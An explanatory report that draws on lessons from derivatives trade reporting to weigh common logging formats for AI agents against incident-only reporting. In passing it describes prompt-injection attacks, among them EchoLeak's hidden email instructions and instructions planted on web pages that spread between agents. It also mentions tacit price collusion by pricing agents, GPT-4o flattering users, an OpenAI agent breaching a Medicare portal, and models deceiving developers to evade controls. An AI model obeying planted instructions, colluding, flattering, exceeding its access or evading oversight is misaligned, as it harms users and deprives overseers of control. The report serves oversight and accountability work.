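# What derivatives trade reporting data failures teach about standardized logging of AI agent actions

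## Trade reports and AI agent logs: the background

Trade reporting is a legal duty to send the details of financial contracts to a central database that public authorities can search. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments imposed this duty for derivatives that banks and their customers negotiate privately, but the authorities had trouble using the data for years. Companies have now begun to let AI systems negotiate, order and pay on their behalf, and each organisation in such a deal keeps its own record. Researchers and governments are considering whether those records should follow a common standard. They can draw on more than a decade of experience with derivatives reporting, which also tried to make separate firms' records compatible.

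### Derivatives and the crisis of 2008

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of wheat. Companies and farmers use derivatives to protect themselves against price changes, and investors use them to bet on those changes. Some derivatives trade on exchanges in a standard form. Others are over-the-counter (OTC), meaning that two parties agree the contract privately and can shape its terms to their needs. In the 2014 speech *Disruptive Data*, Scott O'Malia, then a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and swaps, put the OTC market at nearly $700 trillion. This "notional" figure is the sum of the amounts from which the parties calculate their payments, and they owe each other far less.

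Before 2008, the only records of a private derivatives contract were often in the parties' own books. In the United States, a law passed in 2000 had barred federal and state authorities from regulating the market for these contracts. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, it had more than $600 billion of bank and bond debt, according to *Three market implications of the Lehman bankruptcy* (2008), published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Lehman's derivatives were harder to assess than its debt. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, later established that a month before the collapse, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures those derivatives created.

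The insurer AIG nearly failed in the same month. It had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a borrower defaults or a security loses value, and no rule had required it to set aside capital for them. When AIG could not pay, the US government rescued it because it feared the losses would spread through other firms. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that AIG's senior managers had not known the terms and risks of these contracts.

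Missing data made the 2008 panic worse. Suppose bank X owed money to bank Y, and Y owed money to bank Z. If X failed, Z needed to know how much X owed Y, but neither Z nor a regulator could look that up. The safe course for Z was to stop dealing with Y. Three years later, in the newspaper column *Derivatives timebomb is still ticking*, Prosser recalled that working out who owed what to whom had been almost impossible because no central source of data existed.

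Better records would not have prevented the losses, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission attributed to the collapse of the housing bubble and to heavy borrowing. The Commission also found that regulators had the power to act in many areas and did not use it. But it said that millions of derivatives contracts between the largest institutions were "unseen and unknown", and that this added to the uncertainty and helped to bring on the government rescues.

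In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that firms should report over-the-counter (OTC) derivative contracts to trade repositories. A trade repository is a licensed database that collects these reports and passes them to authorities; US law calls it a swap data repository. The leaders also wanted standard contracts to trade on exchanges or electronic platforms and to pass through central clearing houses, with higher capital and margin requirements for the rest. They asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, to assess whether these measures were enough to make the market more transparent, reduce risk to the financial system and protect against market abuse. The FSB's *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting* (2015) restates these aims, which require different uses of the same data. An authority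 has to add up everything one bank owes across thousands of contracts to judge the risk in the system, but it may need a handful of trades in their exact order to investigate abuse.

### One swap, from the parties to the authority

Suppose a manufacturer has borrowed €50 million at an interest rate that moves with the market, and wants predictable costs. It agrees a common contract with a bank, called an interest rate swap. For five years, the manufacturer will pay the bank a fixed 3% a year on €50 million, and the bank will pay the manufacturer the market rate on the same sum. They never exchange the €50 million itself. If the market rate is 4% in some year, the bank owes €2 million and the manufacturer owes €1.5 million, so the bank pays the €500,000 difference, which offsets the higher interest on the manufacturer's loan.

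Each party enters the swap in its own computer system. To report it, a party has to turn this entry into a list of fields: who the parties are, the type of product, the notional amount, the fixed rate, and the start and end dates. A schema defines which fields a record has, what each one means and what values it may take. Under a dual-sided rule, such as the European Union's, both parties must in principle report the swap, but the EU makes an exception for smaller users of derivatives. Since June 2020, the bank has been legally responsible for both reports when its customer is a non-financial company below a set threshold, as an ordinary manufacturer would be. Under a single-sided rule, such as that of the United States, only one party reports, which in a case like this would be the bank.

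The report then goes to a trade repository. REGIS-TR, a repository authorised in the EU in 2013, describes its job as receiving, validating and storing the data and distributing it to national authorities. To validate a report, the repository checks it automatically when it arrives. If the end date is missing or the amount field contains letters, the repository can reject the report, and the sender has to correct it.

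When each party sends its own report, the reports are then reconciled in two steps. Pairing finds the two reports that describe the same swap, and matching then compares them field by field. If the manufacturer reported for itself and entered €5 million where the bank entered €50 million, each report could pass validation, and only matching would reveal the difference.

An authority may use the reports to work out, for instance, how much the bank would owe all its customers together if interest rates rose by two percentage points. For this, the bank must appear under the same code in every report (the legal entity identifier, or LEI). Each swap needs its own code so that nobody counts it twice (the unique transaction identifier, or UTI), and swaps of the same type need a shared code (the unique product identifier, or UPI). The authority also needs software that can handle the volume. Firms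 send further messages whenever a contract changes, and in 2014 a single US repository estimated that it handled 60 million messages a week. REGIS-TR has counted more than 53 billion since EU reporting began.

The G20 commitment became law at different speeds. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act required firms to report all swaps. In the EU, the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) imposed the reporting duty, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the repositories. More than a year after US reporting began, the CFTC still could not measure risk exposures from the data, as O'Malia admitted. Both jurisdictions later rewrote their rules, and the EU may do so again. ESMA (2026) has proposed a single framework in which firms would report each transaction once and several authorities would reuse the data. This would require new legislation.

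| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2009 | G20 leaders commit to the reporting of OTC derivatives |
| End of 2012 | Reporting begins in the United States |
| 12 February 2014 | Reporting begins in the EU under EMIR |
| 2022 | Rewritten US reporting rules take effect |
| April 2024 | Rewritten EU reporting rules, EMIR REFIT, take effect |
| 2 July 2026 | ESMA publishes its "report once" proposal |

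### AI agents, tool calls and logs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools to reach a goal, with limited human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines the agents now in commercial use by a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. The core of the agent is a language model, which takes in text (and sometimes images) and produces text. Ordinary software around the model, often called scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back in.

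An agent turns text into action through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to do something. To buy parts, the model writes the name of an ordering tool and the values the tool needs, such as an item number, a quantity and a delivery address. The scaffolding sends this request to the supplier's system, and the reply, perhaps an order number, goes back to the model as input for its next step. A wrong digit in the request can cause the supplier to ship the wrong item or quantity. Other tools read files, browse the web or move money from an account.

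Several organisations may be involved in one agent's work. A developer trains the model, an operator runs the agent, which acts on the operator's behalf, and a platform company may supply the software in between. An agent can also pass part of its work to a second agent, called a sub-agent. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in 2026, they found that few had deliberately connected several agents. In commerce between organisations, the use of agents was more advanced on one side of the transaction. Agents from the company Pactum were negotiating with suppliers for the retailer Walmart, but the suppliers' negotiators were still human. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases and lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made the transaction. Using agents on both sides of a purchase would require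 only a small extension of existing systems.

An agent log is the time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and results. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what a full log contains:

- the standing instructions from the developer or operator, and the user's request;
- outside material the agent took in, such as a web page or an email;
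- the model's reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem before acting;
- its answers and tool calls, and what the tools returned;
- times, and identifiers for the user, the session and the model;
- separate records from parts of the scaffolding, such as filters.

Their example of why this matters is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers found in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described the attack and Microsoft fixed it, but nobody outside the company could establish exactly why the agent had complied. To find out, an investigator would have needed the email as the agent received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning trace. Even a full log might not explain the agent's action, because the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the process that produced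 the action.

### The order for 10,000 units

This report uses one invented example throughout. Company A uses a purchasing agent, which runs on platform P with a model from developer M. An employee of A tells the agent to buy 1,000 units of a machine part. The agent hands the task to a sub-agent, also on P. The sub-agent orders 10,000 units instead of 1,000 from supplier B's sales agent and pays through payment service C. A discovers the mistake when the parts arrive.

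All five organisations have kept records.

| Organisation | What it holds | What it cannot tell from this |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | The employee's instruction for 1,000 units, the agent's spending limit, the invoice | What happened between the instruction and the invoice |
| Platform P | The message that handed over the task, the tool calls to B and C | Why the model chose 10,000, and how B understood the order |
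| Developer M | The text that entered and left the model, with its reasoning trace | Which purchase the text belonged to, and whether any goods moved |
| Supplier B | Its sales agent's messages, the order for 10,000, the dispatch note | That A wanted 1,000 |
| Payment service C | Payer, payee, amount, time and authorisation | What the money bought, and how much of it |

To B and C, the transaction looks normal because a customer placed an order and paid for it. The error becomes visible only when someone compares A's instruction with B's order, and even then it could have several causes. The purchasing agent may have written 10,000 when it handed over the task. P has that message but would need A's instruction to know that the number was wrong. Alternatively, B's sales agent may have quoted a price per pack of ten, and the sub-agent may have taken 1,000 to be the number of packs. To confirm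 this, an investigator would want the quotation from B and the reasoning trace from M. Reid and colleagues regard such misunderstandings as a particular danger between organisations, since two agents can attach different meanings to a field with the same name, such as "deadline".

Timing can also matter. Reid and colleagues construct a case in which a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then notices that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The record of the sale would look normal. An investigator could find the fault only by comparing when the limit changed in the buyer's access system with when the deal closed.

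In A's case, each organisation files the purchase under a different identifier: A uses a request number, P a session, M the account of its customer P, B an order number and C a payment reference. Their clocks may also differ. A patient investigator could probably match the records of a single large order by time and amount, but this would soon become unworkable if A's agents placed thousands of similar orders a day. Delay makes this harder still. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 the developer Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If M had the same policy and the goods took six weeks to arrive, the reasoning trace might already be gone. Reid and colleagues call the general problem a "broken attribution chain", in which each organisation can log its own agents but nobody can join the logs of different organisations.

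Regulators were in much the same position with Lehman's contracts in 2008. Lehman and each firm that had dealt with it had records in their own books, but no one had arranged beforehand for those records to be put together. What would A, P, M, B and C have to agree on before the order goes out so that someone could join their fragments afterwards?

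## The case for a common log format shared across organisations

Supporters of a common format want A, P, M, B and C to agree, before the order goes out, to put the same reference number on their records of the purchase and to describe what happened in fields that mean the same thing to all of them. Each organisation would still keep its own log. An investigator could then ask all five for their records with that number and put them in sequence.

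### Joining logs after the fact

Supporters of a common format argue that it is not enough to let organisations log as they like and translate their logs when something goes wrong, because much of what an investigator needs will not be in any of the logs. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), observe that a traditional log typically records a payment but does not clearly tie it to the user's request, to an approval or to the agents that passed the task along. C's record of A's payment has the same gap. Translation cannot supply these links later if nobody recorded them at the time.

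An agent's authority is even harder to reconstruct, because it can change while the agent is working. Kuehlewind and Birkholz give the example of a procurement agent that manages orders and stock for days or weeks, while the company changes its policies and people grant new approvals. They want a separate record of every change, showing the old and new permissions, who made the change and when. An investigator could then find the spending limit that applied when an agent closed a deal, even if the company had lowered it during the negotiation.

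*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another proposal to the IETF, makes two further criticisms of existing logs. Vendors categorise agent actions differently, which makes their agents hard to compare, and they don't have to write records at any particular moment. A record written before a payment can show that a check came first, but one written afterwards shows only that the payment happened. The proposal therefore requires each record to be marked as written before, during or after the action.

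Reid and colleagues propose building a shared audit system from the logs that organisations already keep. The system would have to link every agent to a person or organisation that others can verify, and make any tampering with the log detectable. Each participant would also sign the records of its own agents' actions with a cryptographic mark that only it can produce and anyone can check. They note that a signature commits the participant to its account of an action, such as an order for 10,000 parts, but does not prove that the action took place.

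They also want participants to agree on the meaning of terms such as "delivery" and "place order", and to have both agents confirm the terms of a deal in a structured form before it becomes binding. This might have prevented A's problem. If the sub-agent did confuse parts with packs of ten, a form with a field for the number of single parts would have required it to enter 10,000, which A could have compared with its own request.

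Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year, and that sealing and signing each record takes about two milliseconds. His records leave out prompts, answers and reasoning, so a log that included them would be larger.

### Patterns that no single organisation can see

A common format would also let someone examine thousands of transactions together. Suppose B's sales agent comes from a software vendor that supplies the same agent to forty other parts makers. In one month, each of them takes back a single oversized order and blames the customer. None has much reason to suspect the agent, but someone who could search all the logs for returned orders and sort them by the version of the agent that took each order would probably suspect it.

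An organisation can see everything its own agents do and still miss the pattern they are part of, which Reid and colleagues call the "population-scale monitoring gap". Their examples include attacks that spread from agent to agent. An attacker hides instructions in a public web page, an agent reads them and passes them on, and each organisation along the way notices at most an unexpected request to another program or an oddly worded message. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that found 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

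Pricing is another example. Agents that set prices for competing sellers can each learn that rivals match every price cut, and settle on high prices without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms that did not use language models.

The petrol case is weaker support for common logs than it first appears, because the evidence came from the margins, not the inner workings of the algorithms. In Reid and colleagues' example of a marketplace, the first warning might come from the sellers' logs of their agents' reasoning, but the marketplace can still find the matching price rises in its own data without it. For harms that show up in prices or volumes, data on outcomes may be enough for a first warning. The argument for comparable logs is stronger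 for an attack that spreads through messages, because it leaves no such public trace.

### What the proposed formats record

Existing proposals record different things because they serve different purposes. Sharif wants evidence that controls worked, so in a system that EU law classes as high-risk, the log must record the decision to allow a payment before the agent pays, and then record the result. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, want to preserve a whole session, from the user's first message to the last reply from a tool, so that someone can replay it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want to trace authority from the user through each agent to the service that finally acts.

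Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* is part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, software that checks what agents do against an operator's rules. The specification's records mostly show whether the software allowed an action, denied it, sent it to a human for approval, or allowed it and flagged it for review.

Some of these formats replace text with a hash, a short code computed from the text. The same text always gives the same code, and any change to the text gives a different one, but nobody can recover the text from the code.

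| Format | Identity | Categories of action or event | Delegation | Reasoning text | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | Agent, its software version and session; model optional | Tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error, lifecycle | Receiving agent and its trust level; hash of the task; optional limits | Optional hash only | Individual draft, second version, August 2026 |
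| Birkholz and colleagues | Session, model and model provider | Message, tool call, tool result, reasoning, system event | No dedicated field | Full text where the agent exposes it, sometimes encrypted | Individual draft, second version, August 2026 |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Acting agent, the user it acts for, and a trace number that all parties share | Interaction, action, delegation, change of authorisation | Who delegated to whom, with what permissions and until when; the whole chain of agents | No field of its own; a linked conversation record could hold it | Individual draft, first version; expired 19 November 2026 |
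| Microsoft | Agent; optionally the target agent, the approver, the session and a trace number | Twelve kinds, such as policy check, blocked tool call and request for human review | Target agent and approver, but no chain | No dedicated field; a short reason for the decision | Draft specification for a software toolkit |

Some of these proposals could be used together. Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe a framework and name the format from Birkholz and colleagues as the main candidate for recording conversations between users and agents. The framework's field names are placeholders that eleven further specifications would have to replace.

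Even the basic categories of log entry are not settled. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) cut its entry types from seven to four in a working text of 18 February. The version they submitted to the IETF with Steele later that month had five, because it separated a tool call from its result. Another IETF draft would connect this format to vCon, which records conversations between people and has much of the same scope.

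Software engineers have long had to follow one request through many computers, and they commonly use OpenTelemetry, an open standard with conventions for generative AI. It gives the whole request a trace ID and each step a span ID, and a step can also carry the ID of the one that led to it. Microsoft uses these identifiers to connect events from different parts of its toolkit. Kuehlewind and Birkholz think a related web standard for passing such identifiers between systems could serve as a basis, but they would have to add identity, delegation and authorisation to it. A trace ID alone could show that A's request led to B's order, but not whether A had allowed an order of that size.

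Sharif and Microsoft also disagree about what should happen when logging slows the agent down. For high-risk systems, Sharif requires the agent to wait, so a payment can't go through until it has been recorded. Microsoft's rule is that logging must never delay a decision. Its software holds events in a queue, 1,024 long by default, and discards the oldest when the queue is full. An operator who wants a fast agent may well prefer this, but it means that a record an investigator needs could be missing just because the queue filled up.

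### The order for 10,000 units in two formats

The sub-agent's order to B shows how much the choice of format matters. The table compares what an investigator would find in P's log if P had used Sharif's format with what they would find if P had used the format from Birkholz and colleagues.

| Question | Sharif | Birkholz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How many parts did the sub-agent order? | A hash of the order's details | 10,000, in the text of the tool call |
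| Who gave it the task? | The purchasing agent, whose delegation record names the sub-agent | A message with the label "user", which is also the label for the employee's message |
| What was the task? | A hash of the description | The text of the message |
| Why 10,000? | At most a hash of the reasoning | The reasoning text, if M exposes it |
| Did a check come before the order? | A record from before the order, if the system had to make one | No dedicated field |
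| When did it happen? | A time on every record | A time, if the software added one |

Sharif's log would let the investigator confirm a suspicion but would do little to help form one. If A or B produced a copy of the order, the investigator could compute its hash and compare it with the one in P's log. Without a copy, the hash is almost useless, although someone who knew every other detail of the order could try different quantities until a hash matched. An optional field for the estimated cost might also reveal the mistake. Sharif allows but does not require operators to keep the full text in a separate system with its own access controls, so the figure of 10,000 may be recorded there.

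Each record must also include an outcome, and Sharif defines "success" as an action that completed as intended. The order for 10,000 would very likely count as a success, because B accepted it.

The format from Birkholz and colleagues records the number in readable form, along with everything else in the session, perhaps including B's prices, delivery addresses and whatever the employee typed. Sharif uses hashes to keep such material out of the log. Birkholz and colleagues accept that their records may contain personal data and confidential reasoning, and rely on access controls to protect them. Logs in the two formats are hard to reconcile afterwards because a program can't recover the full text from a hash. If P logs in one format and B in the other, an investigator can combine their logs only at the level of detail in the less detailed one.

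A common format can also leave the contents of an action unstandardised. Birkholz and colleagues keep the contents of a tool call in whatever form the tool uses. They designed much of their format around agents that write software, so it has fields for the code repository and the lines that an agent changed, but none for price or quantity. One supplier's system might record "qty: 1000" and another "units: 10000" for the same delivery, because the first counts packs and the second counts parts, and both logs would conform to the format. A derivatives report, by contrast, has a dedicated field for the notional amount. Anyone adding up orders across suppliers would need a further agreement on how to record the contents of an order.

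Neither format has a dedicated field for a number that A, P and B would all share. In both, the session number belongs to one session of one agent. Sharif suggests lining up the logs of several agents by the times at which one agent handed work to another, which would be fragile at high volumes. He also requires an agent that splits into parallel paths to record the number of each new session when it delegates, but he defines no delegation field for that number.

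Kuehlewind and Birkholz provide a shared trace ID, which would appear on the employee's request, on the handover to the sub-agent and on B's record of the order. But their sample record of an action names only the service and the operation, not the contents. A permission to place orders covers 10,000 parts as well as 1,000, so an auditor who checked only permissions would find nothing wrong. Combining the trace ID with the full text that Birkholz and colleagues keep would come closest to explaining A's order.

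Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe a drawback of that combination. A trace ID that travels from A to B reveals that a larger piece of work exists and roughly how big it is, and the accompanying list of agents identifies who took part earlier. A supplier could learn a good deal about a customer's business from this. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list at the boundary with a code that only A's side can decipher, but an outside investigator would then depend on A's cooperation again. They also suggest encrypting the trace ID so that only a particular auditor can read it, though someone would first have to choose that auditor.

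### Who would use the format and who would read the records

None of the three Internet-Drafts in the comparison is a standard. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless its authors replace it. When Birkholz and colleagues presented theirs at the IETF's 125th meeting, they said the IETF had no cross-vendor standard for verifiable agent records. Their later revision, dated 31 August 2026, still lists cross-vendor use as a goal.

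A formal standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. It covers the capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems and a model of the information to record, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage. A related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage, and neither was final. Both relate to the logging duties in the EU AI Act.

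The stated scope of ISO/IEC 24970 is AI systems in general, and it does not mention joining the logs of different organisations. Companies also cannot assume that the drafts already fit the standard. Sharif explains how his format supports ISO/IEC 24970, but he describes the standard as covering the life cycle of AI systems, when its subject is logging, so he would have to redo that part of the comparison.

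Publishing a standard would not ensure its adoption, since companies can ignore a technical standard unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. Reid and colleagues think adoption is most likely where organisations share a platform or marketplace whose owner can require logging as a condition of participation. They consider such terms essential against price collusion, because the sellers who would have to monitor their agents profit from it. P could impose a format on A's two agents in this way, but could impose one on B or C only if they also used P. On the open web, nobody can impose such terms.

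Reid and colleagues warn that if Microsoft, Amazon and Google build agents on incompatible systems, their customers will struggle to use the same shared infrastructure. The software that would connect the vendors' different ways of identifying agents has "no clear institutional home yet". Sharif's log format can add to this problem because every record must state the agent's trust level, on a scale that Sharif defines in a separate proposal. A company that adopted the format would also take on part of his identity scheme. Reid and colleagues identify such gaps for policymakers but make no recommendation on whether governments should require a common format.

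None of the proposals names an equivalent of the trade repository to receive the records. Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe an audit store, a public or semi-public register that proves a record existed at a given time, and an auditor who reads the records. Different organisations could fill these roles, but Kuehlewind and Birkholz do not propose any. Sharif recommends that someone other than the agent's operator control one copy of the log, and suggests a compliance team or an outside auditor. If A chose its own compliance team, the copy would stay inside the company. Microsoft's default setting writes the log to a file that, on many systems, only the file's owner can read, and leaves it to operators to add other destinations. Reid and colleagues want a duty to share incident reports and shared infrastructure that combines data from all participants, but do not settle who would run that infrastructure.

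The checks in the proposals mostly concern one log at a time. Sharif lists eight for software that validates his records, including whether all required fields are present, the times run in order and the hash chain is intact. In derivatives reporting terms, these checks validate records but do not pair or match them. P's and B's logs of the order for 10,000 could both pass all eight.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz come closer to comparing two accounts of the same event. The service that carries out a request writes its own record of what arrived instead of relying on the agent's version. An auditor could compare B's record of the order with P's, and both with the employee's request. They concede that this fails if B refuses to keep a record or if all the parties collude. They also do not say how the auditor would make the comparison, or who would have to make a correction when two records disagree.

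## The case for keeping logs with operators and reporting only incidents

The alternative is to leave every log where it is. A, P, M, B and C would each keep full records of their own agents for a fixed time, and one of them would send an authority a short report if an agent caused serious harm. The authority could then ask for the logs it needed. Ezell and colleagues have worked out a detailed version of this for AI agents, and most of the laws governments have passed so far take a similar approach.

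### Why the logs might be better left where they are

A full log can hold a company's prices and other confidential material. If the agent reads email, the log can also hold messages from people who never chose to deal with the agent. If every operator sent such logs to one database, anyone who broke into it could read the private business of thousands of companies.

A central database of hashes, as in Sharif's format, would avoid this, but an investigator would still have to get the text from P. The hashes would then prove that P had not altered the text in the meantime. P could offer the same proof without a shared format by lodging a single hash of each day's log with an outsider.

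Nearly all of the records would also show an agent doing what someone had asked. In Sharif's example, an agent writes 10,000 records a day, so a company with a hundred such agents would produce 365 million a year. Even the order for 10,000 parts would not stand out among them, and A did not need a log to notice the oversized delivery.

Logs are only part of what an investigator needs. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI explained that several changes to the training had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Logs of users' conversations would show the flattery but not the training changes. An investigator may also want to rerun the same version of a model under the same conditions, which usually only the developer can arrange.

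Air accident investigation works in a similar way, in that the flight recorder stays in the aircraft and investigators collect it after a crash. But a crash is obvious, whereas an agent can make many mistakes that no one notices. Leaving the logs with operators works only if someone recognises an incident and reports it while the logs still exist, and if the operators then hand over the complete logs.

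### What to report and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into system factors, such as training and scaffolding; contextual factors, such as an unclear task or a malicious web page; and cognitive errors, where the agent overlooks, misunderstands or mishandles something. A's order could involve all three. Training might have left the model prone to unit errors, B's quotation might have been ambiguous, and the sub-agent might have misread it. An investigator would need different kinds of evidence to find out, and Ezell and colleagues divide that evidence between the incident report and a fuller file that the developer or operator keeps.

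| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept, and available to investigators on request |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's activity | Extracts from the log that reveal nothing sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the other components, with times, locations and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| The system | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, harmless settings | Training data and methods, test results, a log of changes between versions; in severe cases, access to the model or the scaffolding code |
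| The tools | Name, version, what each tool lets an agent do, what it needs for access, what user data it collects | What the agent tried to do, what came back, how it gained access, errors, and the state of the tool before and after |

For A's order, the most useful item might be the state of the supplier's shopping cart. If the cart contained 1,000 packs of ten, the investigator would have most of the explanation without needing a reasoning trace.

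Ezell and colleagues want every report to name the exact system version so that investigators can group incidents involving the same system. The forty parts makers with the same faulty sales agent would be easy to connect if they all reported their returned orders, but none of them would call a single return an incident. An authority would learn of the pattern only if the reporting threshold were low enough to include ordinary commercial mistakes, and incident reporting would then start to resemble routine reporting.

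The company would keep the fuller file only for a limited time. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that a company extends if someone opens an investigation, much as Anthropic in 2025 kept material for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They would also keep logs longer from the start where incidents are more likely or more serious, for instance when an agent can buy things through a user's account, and this would include the logs of A's agent.

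Some customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. They suggest that strict conditions for these agreements could at least reduce misuse, but that would not help A, which did not misuse anything.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring this division by law. It uses "provider" for the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it. Its logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and migration control, or for the safety of certain products.

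The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. It prescribes no format, and it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

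Article 19, as reproduced by the legal consultancy activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets the same minimum for deployers. Neither article requires anyone to send the logs to an authority routinely, and neither applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products.

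The European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents, which are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and at most 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The provider may send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

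Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments did not change the Act's general start date, as the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, notes. But it seems to apply to almost nothing before December 2027. The amendments postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and Article 111 exempts systems already on the market when those rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident at once is also delayed, because it is in Article 26. National authorities were not ready either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that only a few countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of a contact point by the summer.

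A separate duty in Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The law firm act legal quotes the article in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also puts the duty on developers. According to the law firm ZwillGen, all developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents. They have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat (Brookings). A report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model (statute reproduced by Counsel Stack). Members of the public can also submit reports, so the state does not depend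 entirely on developers (California Legislature). The law exempts the reports from the state's public records law, but officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

California sets a high threshold for critical safety incidents. They include only death or injury caused by tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

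New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The reported steps do not include a logging format or a deadline for reporting incidents, although the January standards could add them.

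| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | National authority; the AI Office if one company made both model and system, or if the system is part of a very large platform | 15, 10 or 2 days | Applies, but to very few systems before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Serious incident and possible remedies | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
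| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developer | Safety incident | The state | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Six companies | No incident duty among the reported steps | None named | None | Voluntary |

None of these rules would require anyone to report A's order, because buying machine parts is not a high-risk use and nobody was harmed. A would have to rely on its contracts with P, B and C to get their logs, and it has no contract with M.

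### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's disclosures

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

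The delay is a serious problem for any plan in which investigators request logs after an incident, because they cannot request logs of an incident they have not heard about. Under a 30-day retention limit like Anthropic's default in 2025, the logs would have been deleted before the government knew it wanted them.

A reporting duty like California's would probably not have helped. A data breach with minor effects involves no death, injury or catastrophe, so it would very likely fall below the reporting threshold. A lower threshold would bring in more such cases, but also more reports of little interest that the authority would have to sort through.

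According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026), OpenAI had nevertheless published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. These accounts are useful for learning how agents go wrong, but much less useful for comparing companies, since a competitor that published nothing would appear to have had no incidents. Ezell and colleagues had warned a year earlier that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

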